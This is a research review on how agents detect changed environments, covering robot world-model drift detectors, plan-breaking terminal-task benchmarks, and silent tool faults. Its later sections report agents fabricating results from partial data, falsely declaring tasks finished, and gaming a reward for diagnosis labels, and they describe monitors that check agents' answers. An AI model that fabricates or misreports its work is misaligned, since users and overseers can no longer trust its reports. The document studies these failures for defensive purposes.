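A world model can also consist of explicit rules. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, an agent that learns such rules in grid puzzles. Each rule has a starting condition, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent has the yellow key and faces a locked door, unlocking opens the door. WorldCloner flags a change after two violations of the same rule in a row, or after repeated failed predictions from the same state. This identifies which expectation failed, which an overall prediction error does not. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates. Its puzzles were deterministic,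 so a correct rule never failed by chance. In a noisier environment, two failures in a row would be weaker evidence of a change.

In one of Balloch and colleagues' tests, deadly lava became safe to cross, which opened a shorter route to the goal. A DreamerV2 agent kept learning for another 2.5 million steps but never discovered the change. Its old route still worked, so it had no reason to touch the lava, and its world model continued to predict death. WorldCloner found the shortcut only because its actions varied a little, and it took more than 25,000 steps to react. Similarly, an agent that is only reading from a folder won't notice if the folder becomes read-only.

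An agent can't tell from a rise in surprise alone whether the world has changed or a sensor is faulty. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026), which builds on the earlier work, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues found that surprise grew with the amount of noise they added to simulated sensors. If an agent has several sensors, their method searches for the combination that produces the least surprise and ignores the others. If it has only one, the method returns to a hand-set threshold. It rejects any observation whose reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, and the agent acts on its own prediction instead.

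The method improved driving scores in simulations with faulty sensors. But it treats surprise as a reason to distrust the observation. If the world has changed, an agent that rejects an accurate but unexpected image will keep acting on its outdated model. The published results are mainly task scores under sensor noise, so they don't show how often this would happen.

### Drift and failure before detection

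Planted changes are usually sudden, but Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied gradual corruption of an agent's observations in four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). In runs of up to 1,000 steps, Hong shifted the robot's velocity readings after step 300 by an offset that grew by ε at every step. A separate network predicted the next observation, and three families of detectors monitored the squared error of its predictions. One compared a moving average of the error with its normal level, another tracked the error's variance, and the third checked whether the error exceeded a high percentile of its normal values.

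As ε increased, the detection rate rose sharply from near 0% to near 100%. This happened with all three families of detectors and all three network sizes, but the threshold value of ε varied. The ranges below are for the moving-average detectors.

| Robot | Normal squared error | Threshold for ε |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 |
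| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 |

Hopper had by far the most accurate world model but also the highest threshold, so accuracy on normal data was a poor guide to which drifts the detectors would catch. The thresholds probably also depend on the length of the run. An offset that grows at half the rate reaches the same size in twice as many steps, so detectors that miss a drift in 700 steps might catch it in 1,400.

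In Walker2d, the detectors also raised false alarms in 12–44% of runs with almost no drift. At a drift rate of 0.003, detectors that caught more drift also raised proportionally more false alarms, and none did meaningfully better than chance. At the same rate in HalfCheetah and Ant, the detectors were much better at telling drift from no drift.

CUSUM did worst, with false alarms in over 95% of runs without drift. Hong attributes this to prediction errors that are not steady even under normal conditions. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, got a CUSUM to work on a DreamerV3 walker by comparing each new value of the model's prediction loss with recent values instead of a fixed baseline. This detector raised an alarm 200–1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no earlier false alarm in three runs. All three runs started from the same trained agent, so they are limited evidence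 about the false-alarm rate. A moving baseline also shifts along with gradual change, so the detector would probably miss the kind of slow drift Hong studied.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At ε = 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector fired. About half of the runs ended in a fall even with almost no drift, but over nearly the whole range of drift rates, more than 99% did. Hong attributes the missing alarms to the detectors needing about 50 steps of data after the drift begins. This fits the variance detector, which uses a window of 50 steps, but the percentile detector needs only five. The prediction errors before the fall were probably also unremarkable, and if so, a shorter window would not have given a warning.

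### Is periodic drift invisible?

Hong also tested an offset that rises and falls in a regular cycle of 100 steps:

offset after t steps = ε sin(2πt / 100)

No detector caught periodic drift in any robot, even at ε = 0.5. Hong concludes that no monitor based on prediction error can detect it, because positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle.

That explanation doesn't work for squared errors, because squaring removes the sign. If an offset shifts the error by +0.3 in one half of the cycle and −0.3 in the other, the shifts average to zero, but their squares average 0.09.

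The comparison with steady drift is also uneven. At the same ε, steady drift reaches an offset of 700ε by the end of a run, while periodic drift never exceeds ε. Hong's main supporting measurement used ε = 0.01 in HalfCheetah, so the largest offsets were 7 for steady drift and 0.01 for periodic drift. The power of the error signal rose to about 200 times its normal level under steady drift and was 0.8 times normal under periodic drift. The 700-fold difference in offset could explain that gap by itself.

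However, the size of the offset does not fully explain which changes were detected. The periodic offset reached 0.5 at ε = 0.5 and went undetected, while the most sensitive moving-average detectors in HalfCheetah caught steady drift at ε = 0.0003, where the offset never exceeded 0.21.

Another possible explanation is that successive observations share nearly the same offset, but this should hide steady drift even better than periodic drift. The network predicts the next reading from the current one, so if the current velocity reading is 0.5 too high, both the prediction and the next reading will be roughly 0.5 too high. The two offsets mostly cancel, leaving only the change from one step to the next. That change is at most 0.03 for periodic drift at ε = 0.5, compared with 0.0003 for steady drift. One remaining possibility, which Hong did not test, is that a lasting offset in one direction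 gradually alters how the robot moves, until it reaches states that the network predicts badly, while a periodic offset reverses too soon to have this effect.

In Walker2d, the detectors raise false alarms in 12–44% of runs with almost no drift, so they should fire in a similar share of runs with periodic drift. But Hong describes the detection rates in those runs as indistinguishable from zero, which raises a further doubt about the results. Hong may have subtracted the false alarms but doesn't mention doing so for this experiment, and the code is not yet public.

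Observations can contain evidence of drift even when a detector raises no alarm. Hong changed only the velocity readings, so they would have disagreed with how far the joints moved, and a detector that checked velocities against positions might have detected the mismatch. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that these detectors missed periodic offsets of up to 0.5. A fairer test would give both kinds of drift the same maximum offset.

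### When prediction error misleads

A fault can even reduce prediction error. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, point out that a weakened motor moves a robot less, and smaller movements are easier to predict. The total error also mixes the effect of the fault with the model's ordinary mistakes. Their method calculates how a fault would change the world model's prediction and counts only the part of the error in that direction. Its AUROC was up to 0.38 higher than that of the total error. On a real robot arm, it identified an offset in the base joint that no joint sensor registered, and correcting for the offset cut the reaching error from 36 mm to 3–5 mm. The method is less general than using the total error because it needs a family of faults specified in advance, such as commands that come out rotated or scaled.

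Methods based only on prediction error also struggle with noisy observations. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested detectors on 240 runs of a real robotic crane, some with weakened motors or a blow to the load. They scored detectors by average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over alarm thresholds. Three methods based on prediction error alone scored 0.77–0.86 with precise motion tracking but 0.41–0.53 with ordinary cameras. AWARE, which also estimates hidden properties such as motor strength from recent movements, fell only from 0.93 to 0.77. With cameras alone, it identified the weakened motor 88% of the time.

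Even an accurately measured prediction error may be only weakly related to whether a plan will work. In a simulated block-pushing task, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that unfamiliar conditions raised the error, but the errors in successful and failed runs still largely overlapped.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse which of two actions looks better. Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 49.5%, but the world model predicts 50.5% for B. The agent will choose B, and by Lorden's formula, detecting the error would take about 46,000 tries at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 steps. So an agent may not have chosen the best plan even if no alarm has gone off. The proof doesn't show that undetected errors do much harm, since choosing B here lowers the success rate by only half a percentage point.

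### Agents without a separate predictor

Many robots use a policy that turns observations into actions without making an explicit prediction, so their monitors look for signs of coming failure instead of prediction error. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also highly uncertain. This method predicted 91% of failures, and requiring both signs produced far fewer false alarms than requiring just one. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) monitors the policy's activations. One version caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, typically 10 steps after the failure had begun. A test on a real robot was less conclusive because it included few attempts. It had 13% false alarms and an AUROC of 0.84, with a 95% interval from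 0.64 to 1.00. Like the probes on language models, these monitors flag failures from any cause, not only from a wrong belief.

For language-model agents, the simulations are better evidence about the obstacles to detecting a change than about how quickly or accurately the agents would detect one. Those obstacles include changes that happen away from the agent's usual route and failures that come before any alarm. The detection delays and false-alarm rates come from systems that predict every observation and have a record of their normal errors, while a language-model agent in a terminal usually has neither the predictions nor the record.

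Someone with access to the model's token probabilities could use them to measure how improbable a command's output is. This would be the closest equivalent of prediction error, but it would share a weakness of the activation detectors. It would score a harmless random file name as very surprising and may score a common phrase such as "permission denied" as only mildly surprising.

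## Language-model agents facing changes that break their plans

Language-model agents rarely state predictions that can be checked, so experimenters can instead break something an agent's plan depends on and see whether the plan changes. The read-only folder comes from one such experiment. Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline that automatically makes plan-breaking changes to tasks. They used it to test seven models on 345 pairs of tasks, each with an original and a changed version.

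### How AGNI breaks an assumption

AGNI starts from successful runs because a change picked at random would often leave the agent's plan unaffected or make the task impossible. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt passes the task's automatic tests. Another copy of GPT-5.5 then reads the task, a reference solution and all eight runs, and lists the assumptions the solutions relied on. These can concern what the agent will find, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do, or how commands behave.

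In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. In the original version, agents used the standard command nohup. AGNI added a script that the system finds before the real nohup and that does not start the server. The agent can still succeed by using the real nohup, which is still on the machine, or by starting the server without it. The instructions and tests stay the same, and the agent gets no notice of the change.

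AGNI also writes an adapted solution and runs both it and the original solution in the changed environment. The adapted solution must pass, to confirm that the task is still solvable, and the original must fail, to confirm that the change matters. GPT-5.5 then makes eight new attempts without hints, and at least one must pass. Finally, GPT-5.5 judges these attempts, and AGNI discards the task if any attempt succeeded without adapting to the change or tried to cheat the tests.

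AGNI discards changes that make GPT-5.5 fail every time, which probably raises GPT-5.5's scores somewhat. The assumptions also come from GPT-5.5's solutions, so the changes might have missed other models' plans, but this rarely happened. Every model used the affected file, tool or command in more than 90% of its runs on changed tasks, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

### Success before and after the change

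Singh and colleagues took tasks from the Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2 collections. Each model attempted each version of a task five times. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on the original tasks, then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
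| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average loss (points) | 30.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 |

Every model scored lower on every collection after the change, but a model's original score did not reliably predict how much it would drop. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change and about 12 points lower than either after it.

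Singh and colleagues chose the final pairs to include a mix of easy and hard tasks and of small and large drops in success. The average losses depend on that mix, so they don't estimate how often a real change would defeat an agent. The team also had GPT-5.5 rate how plausible each change was. It gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5, where 4 means a recognisable change in a real deployment.

### Recognising a change and revising the plan

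To find out where agents went wrong on changed Endless Terminals tasks, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs with the stages described earlier. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached each stage.

| | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 47.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong equally often. GPT-5.5's success rate then fell by 3 points between recognising the problem and revising its strategy, while Grok-4.20's fell by 33. Most of Grok-4.20's drop came between recognising the problem and diagnosing it, so it often treated an error as unexpected without working out what had changed.

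Two runs by GPT-5.4-mini on the server task illustrate the difference. In both, the terminal returned "Operation not permitted" when the agent tried to start the server. In the first run, the agent read the log, worked out that nohup was the problem, started the server without it and checked that the server responded. In the second, it kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server working.

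The models that adapted badly often repeated methods that had failed. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed method, or a superficial variant of it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such repeat, Grok-4.20 made another at the next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a failed or only partly successful step in 31% of runs.

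Among runs that found a way around the change, diagnosis was also associated with higher completion rates. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it had diagnosed the problem before revising its strategy, and 20% when it had not. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 96% and 68%. Some of this difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to deal with.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 may partly reflect their reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort, which lets a model write a long chain of thought before each action, while Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and was among the best at adapting, so the setting can't explain the whole gap. Part of the gap may also reflect a lack of technical skill, since a failed fix does not count as a revision.

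### The judge and the missing false-alarm rate

The 80% recognition rate comes close to measuring how often the agent itself noticed the change, but it depends on a language model's judgement. Along with the transcript, the judge received a description of the planted change, the original solution and the test result. It was told to use these only as context and to base each label on what the agent wrote or did. A judge that already knows the answer may still read a vague remark as recognition. It may also miss some recognition, since an agent that recognised the problem without mentioning it would get no credit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using language models to build and evaluate the tasks may introduce biases that their checks do not remove.

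The judge labelled only runs on changed tasks, so there is no false-alarm rate to set beside the 80%. Each model also attempted the original tasks, so the runs needed to measure one already exist. A judge could label both sets without being told which version of the task each run used. The false-alarm rate would be the share of original-task runs labelled as claiming a change.

The changes are also easier to notice than many others an agent could face. All of them make the original solution fail, and in four of the eight examples that Singh and colleagues describe in detail, the usual command produces an error message. The other four are less obvious. In one, AGNI stored log files in a different text encoding, so a search for the word "ERROR" found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 described the zero counts as suspicious and repeated the search, but still reported that the logs contained no errors.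 GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, found the encoding and got the right counts. Changes that cause no visible failure need separate tests.

### Telling the agent what has changed

In another version of the experiment, Singh and colleagues added a note to the instructions that described the change but not how to deal with it. They measured how much of the lost success this recovered:

recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / (success on original task − success when not told)

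On Endless Terminals, recovery averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. At the average rate, agents would regain about 22 of the 30.7 points lost on average, leaving a loss of about 9. Those 9 points reflect how hard the task is under the new conditions, even for an agent that knows about them.

The 22 points reflect more than the effect of noticing the change, because the note also gives the agent a diagnosis by naming the changed component and describing its new behaviour. This keeps the agent from using some of its 32 permitted turns on a plan that can't work. Since agents such as Grok-4.20 recognised most changes without a note, much of the benefit to them probably came from the diagnosis. A monitor that only warned an agent that something was wrong would probably help less.

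More reasoning between actions helped some models. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its loss relative to the original tasks shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3% on changed tasks, but it improved almost as much on the original tasks, so its loss fell only from 52.8 to 48.9 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort, at 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

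### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues then trained small models to see whether agents can learn to adapt. They mainly used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. They compared it with ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, and so trains the agent's world model directly.

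The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on Endless Terminals tasks it had not seen in training. The last column is success on changed tasks as a share of success on original ones.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
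| GRPO, half of the tasks changed | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training improved the agent's success on the tasks but didn't help it maintain that success when conditions changed. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half raised success on changed tasks from 11.1% to 29.5% without lowering it on the original ones. The same change in training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success on changed tasks from 24.6% to 35.5%. ECHO's result suggests learning to predict the terminal's output also helps, though the ECHO-trained model was better at the original tasks too.

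Singh and colleagues used the same pipeline to produce the changes for training and testing, so the agents may have learned which kinds of change AGNI tends to make. On TB-Lite, a different collection of tasks, training in changed environments raised the smaller model's success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. TB-Lite was very hard for the model, so this result is weak evidence of how well the skill transfers.

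For the last row of the table, the agent had to label every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Success on changed tasks rose from 29.5% to 32.6% when the labels were required only after training, and to 37.9% when the agent was trained with them from the start. The labels may help because they make the agent consider whether its plan is still working before it chooses the next command.

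Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly was much less useful. In one scheme, if the agent followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label, it earned credit for trying new fixes. The agent then used one of those labels within two commands of a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%, and the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. The agent had learned to use the labels more often without getting better at diagnosis. Developers who train agents to report changes in their surroundings could run into the same problem, because rewarding reports can also reward false alarms.

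### Useful surprises that agents ignore

Agents also tend to keep to their plans when they come across something unexpected that would help. Engländer and colleagues found that agents often didn't use planted solutions they came across in terminal tasks, and that this happened much more often on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars. They added a command to AppWorld whose help text stated that it returned the complete solution. GPT-OSS-120B received this text in 97.5% of its runs but used the command in only 0.5%, though it may have treated the ready-made answer as cheating.

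How often agents used a solution they had found depended on their reasoning effort and tools, even when the solution was the same. GPT-OSS-120B used a solution it had found in 45.7% of terminal runs with high reasoning effort and 17.7% with low. On programming tasks, adding a dedicated file editor to the command line made agents better at the tasks but less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor start editing right away instead of first examining their surroundings.

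Like ordinary GRPO training in AGNI, narrow training on familiar tasks made an agent better at its usual methods but no more responsive to the unexpected. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with planted solutions. The AppWorld-trained copy succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten attempts allowed per task, it solved slightly fewer tasks (65.8% against 69.0%).

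### Hidden rules that change partway through

AGNI's changes are all in place before the agent starts. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on changes that happen during a task. The models tested include several newer than GPT-5.5.

In each of 256 episodes, the agent plays a decision-maker such as a production planner. It handles 12 batches of eight cases each. For each case, it sees eight numbers and chooses one of four actions. A hidden rule sets each action's score based on three of the eight numbers. Before each batch, the agent can invent test cases and see how every action would score.

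After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One of the three relevant numbers stops mattering and another takes its place. The effect of a second number reverses, so a high value now calls for weaker action instead of stronger, or vice versa. The agent reports which numbers matter and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. Wang, Lai and colleagues compare the two reports to determine which changes the agent identified.

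The table gives results for five of the eight models. Accuracy includes partial credit for nearly correct choices and is scaled so that random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Real changes found | Reported changes that were real | Same report before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 58% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 46% | 64% | 22% |
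| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 39% | 78% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 23% | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 9% | 31% | 66% |

Among the six models that had learned something about the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, all six were still 7–19 points below their earlier level.

Agents had more trouble with reversals than with replacements. Across all eight models, they identified only the full replacement in 17.7% of episodes, only the reversal in 4.1%, both in 6.8%, and neither in 71.5%. The scoring accounts for part of this difference. To get credit for a reversal, an agent has to report the right direction both before and after it, so an agent that never learned the original direction can't succeed.

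In one episode, however, GPT-6 Sol had correctly reported before the reversal that a falling production rate called for stronger action. After the reversal, it tested two cases that differed only in that rate, and the results favoured stronger action when the rate was rising. In its final report, it correctly replaced the number that no longer mattered, but despite its own test results, it still reported that a falling rate called for stronger action.

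Extra evidence did not reliably help agents identify changes. By default, the program removes finished cases from the agent's context. When Wang, Lai and colleagues left them in, average accuracy rose by about 10 points across the seven models they tested this way. But the average score for identifying changes, which combines the two middle columns of the table, fell from 22.6 to 20.7. When they required agents to run more test cases, that score rose to 26.1, but accuracy did not improve. As in AGNI, knowing more about a change did not by itself lead to better decisions.

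The third column of figures contains some evidence about false positives, since more than a third of the changes that GPT-6 Sol reported were not real. But these figures come from episodes in which the rule did change, and a difference between two reports may only mean that the agent corrected an earlier mistake. The benchmark includes episodes with a constant rule, but agents report only once in those, at the end, so Wang, Lai and colleagues could not measure how often an agent reports a change when there was none.

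### Beliefs stored as testable claims

One response to these failures is to take the job of checking beliefs away from the language model. In EvoBelief, Wang, Yuan and colleagues store each belief about the environment as a claim that an observation could contradict:

if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will be observed

When the language model's prediction for an action fails, the system proposes claims that might explain the failure and tests them against later events in the task or with deliberate experiments. A claim can normally guide actions only after it has held in at least two separate episodes and with different objects. If counterexamples appear later, the system narrows the claim to the cases where it still holds, or drops it if no supporting evidence remains. Ordinary program code records the claims and their evidence, and determines what counts as evidence.

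Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. A red key matches the door but never opens it. Only the blue key works for the first 20 episodes, and only the green one for the next 20. Two versions add another unexpected rule. In one, the agent can lift the box only when its hands are empty and the door is shut. In the other, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then open it with empty hands. The control uses the same language model and makes the same predictions but doesn't learn from them.

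| Success, episodes 1–20 → 21–40 | Control | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 48% → 50% | 83% → 78% |
| Box needs a shut door | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Door opens in two stages | 2% → 0% | 78% → 82% |

The 62% reflects early episodes that EvoBelief spent on experiments, so the rise to 95% doesn't mean the switch helped. The control's failures show that making predictions is not enough. The control drew its predictions from the same general knowledge as its plans, so it expected the red key to work and never overruled the plan to use it.

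In one sequence of episodes, EvoBelief took two episodes to drop an old belief and another four to establish its replacement. Its rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22, and after the second failure the program set aside the old evidence. The agent completed the task again in episode 24, and an experiment in episode 26 confirmed a new rule about the green key.

EvoBelief can also drop a correct belief. In a simulated plant laboratory, an early version had learned which soil nutrients make seeds grow. It then tried the right nutrients on a patch of soil, saw nothing grow and retired the rule. Growth also requires a seed in the soil, and the agent's observations did not show whether one was there. To reduce such errors, the system counts a test as inconclusive when it can't confirm that the rule's condition held or can't see the outcome. In a household simulation, for example,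 one rule predicted that the agent would see the contents of any container it walked up to. When a container was closed, the system did not count the unseen contents against the rule.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues do not report how often EvoBelief retires correct rules. They tested it in grid worlds that are deterministic, like WorldCloner's puzzles, and note that less predictable environments would need statistical tests instead of a fixed count. A rule can also fail when the environment hasn't changed. In the same sequence of episodes, EvoBelief retired its first rule about the door within three decisions because the rule left out whether the door was already open.

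The language model in EvoBelief is never told that a belief was wrong. Its prompt doesn't contain the stored rules, and when the program replaces one of the model's planned actions, the record the model receives shows the replacement as the model's own action. EvoBelief is therefore closer to an outside monitor that can take control than to an agent that notices its own errors. If asked whether anything had changed, the language model could use only its recent observations, not the evidence against the old rule in the program's records.

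## Stale facts and faulty data that raise no error message

Every change in the AGNI experiments made the original solution fail. Singh and colleagues labelled the runs of two models and found that these models recognised about 80% of the changes. But a command can also succeed and return false information. For example, an agent might list the files in /workspace and get a listing that leaves out half of them. No error message appears and the result looks like the listing of a smaller folder, so the agent has to doubt a normal-looking result to notice the problem.

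Ordinary software often fails without an error message. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a test of programming interfaces in live use. For 44 of the 61 rules that appeared only in the written documentation, a call that broke the rule produced no error. The test found no silent failures for the 111 rules that a machine could check.

### Plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared visible and silent failures on the same tasks. Six models worked through 24 tasks with simulated tools, such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a car's controls. Once in each faulty run, a program either made a tool call fail with an error message or let it succeed and altered the result. An altered result might have a number changed by 20–60%, an item missing from a list or a field replaced. Another language model, which was not told whether the run contained a fault,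 then read the call, the result and the agent's next remarks, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

The same judge also read runs without a fault, which gives the false-alarm rate that the AGNI experiments lack.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

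Some of the agents that objected to a wrong value would have objected to the correct one too. If their share was the same as in the fault-free runs, the share of the other agents that reacted because the value was wrong is:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

The corresponding figure for error messages is 88%. If only 1 result in 100 were wrong, about 2% of the alarms would be true.

These rates are approximate. The judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample. It also read the fault-free runs at their midpoint, while the altered values typically came at the second step. Some altered values could not be detected from the context. An agent can notice a fuel level that exceeds the size of the tank, but a share price that is 30% too high may not contradict anything it has seen.

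The visible errors were a time-out, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. They call for different responses, but Kraishan found that the agents detected them at rates within half a point of each other. This suggests that the agents were reacting mainly to the error message.

Altered values hardly affected the final state of the environment. With altered values, the final state matched that of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. An agent may pass a wrong value on to the user without changing anything in the environment, so a test that checks only the final state would miss the error.

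### A revenue total from half the rows

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line, then introduced nine kinds of fault to see how the agents would answer. Each task had a second route to the right answer. A language model compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the known right ones and classed each as correct, fabricated (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact) or an honest failure (the agent reported that the data were unavailable, or gave no result).

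The share of correct answers ranged from 18.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close behind at 62.9%, but it fabricated an answer in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

In one case, an agent had to add up the revenue in a set of records. The tool returned only half of the rows, without an error, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750. The agent had added real figures correctly, but it wrongly assumed that it had all the rows.

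If the records were in a database, an agent could have detected the missing rows with a simple query for the number of rows, which it could compare with the number it had received. The count would have been correct because the program that shortened results could not shorten a result with only one row.

The table gives the results for six of the nine faults, as percentages of runs across all four agents.

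| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Time-out | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Agents fabricated by far the most answers when they received partial data. They gave the fewest correct answers when they were denied permission, partly because the test environment stopped them from restoring access. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4, a capable agent, could use the visible error to work out what to fix, and its share of correct answers after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%.

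The 38.3% fabrication rate may understate the risk of partial data, because the fault altered the data in only 223 of the 324 runs. In the others, the agent never made the targeted call, or the call returned something the program could not degrade. If all of the roughly 124 fabricated answers came from the 223 runs with altered data, the rate among those runs was 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues also kept the task, tool and timing the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% with partial data and zero with that message. The kind of fault therefore mattered, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in fabrication across all runs. The choice of model accounted for about 4%.

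Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents accept the faulty data as soon as they receive it and never question it. As evidence, they report that in 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. This is weak evidence, because repeating the call would have returned faulty data again, and a suspicious agent might have used another tool instead.

Kaynar and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which agents acted without writing any reasoning first. Fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%. Writing out their reasoning apparently gave agents a chance to question the data. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. But Kraishan counted only the doubts that agents expressed. The reasoning models also changed their next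 action 10.4 points more often, so they may have noticed some faults without mentioning them.

Instructing agents to report missing data and never invent a value helped when the fault was visible, cutting the fabrication rate after a permission error from 15% to 6%. It did not help when the data was partial, because an agent that believes it has all the rows does not think it is inventing anything. In that case, the rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it.

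### A monitor for the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added an outside monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error appears in a run, the monitor reviews every step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool result. If the answer contains no figure to check, the code prompts the agent to restate it. The code also recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The language model judges only whether the answer addresses the right question. After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once.

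An earlier version asked the language model directly whether the answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, so Kaynar and colleagues moved most of the checks into code.

Across all faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's advice on what to do next, not from better detection. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps. It made Claude Haiku 4.5 more cautious, lowering its fabrication rate by 6.9 points but also its share of correct answers by 5.7 points. The published results cover only runs with a planned fault, so they do not show how often the monitor would interfere with an agent that had correct data.

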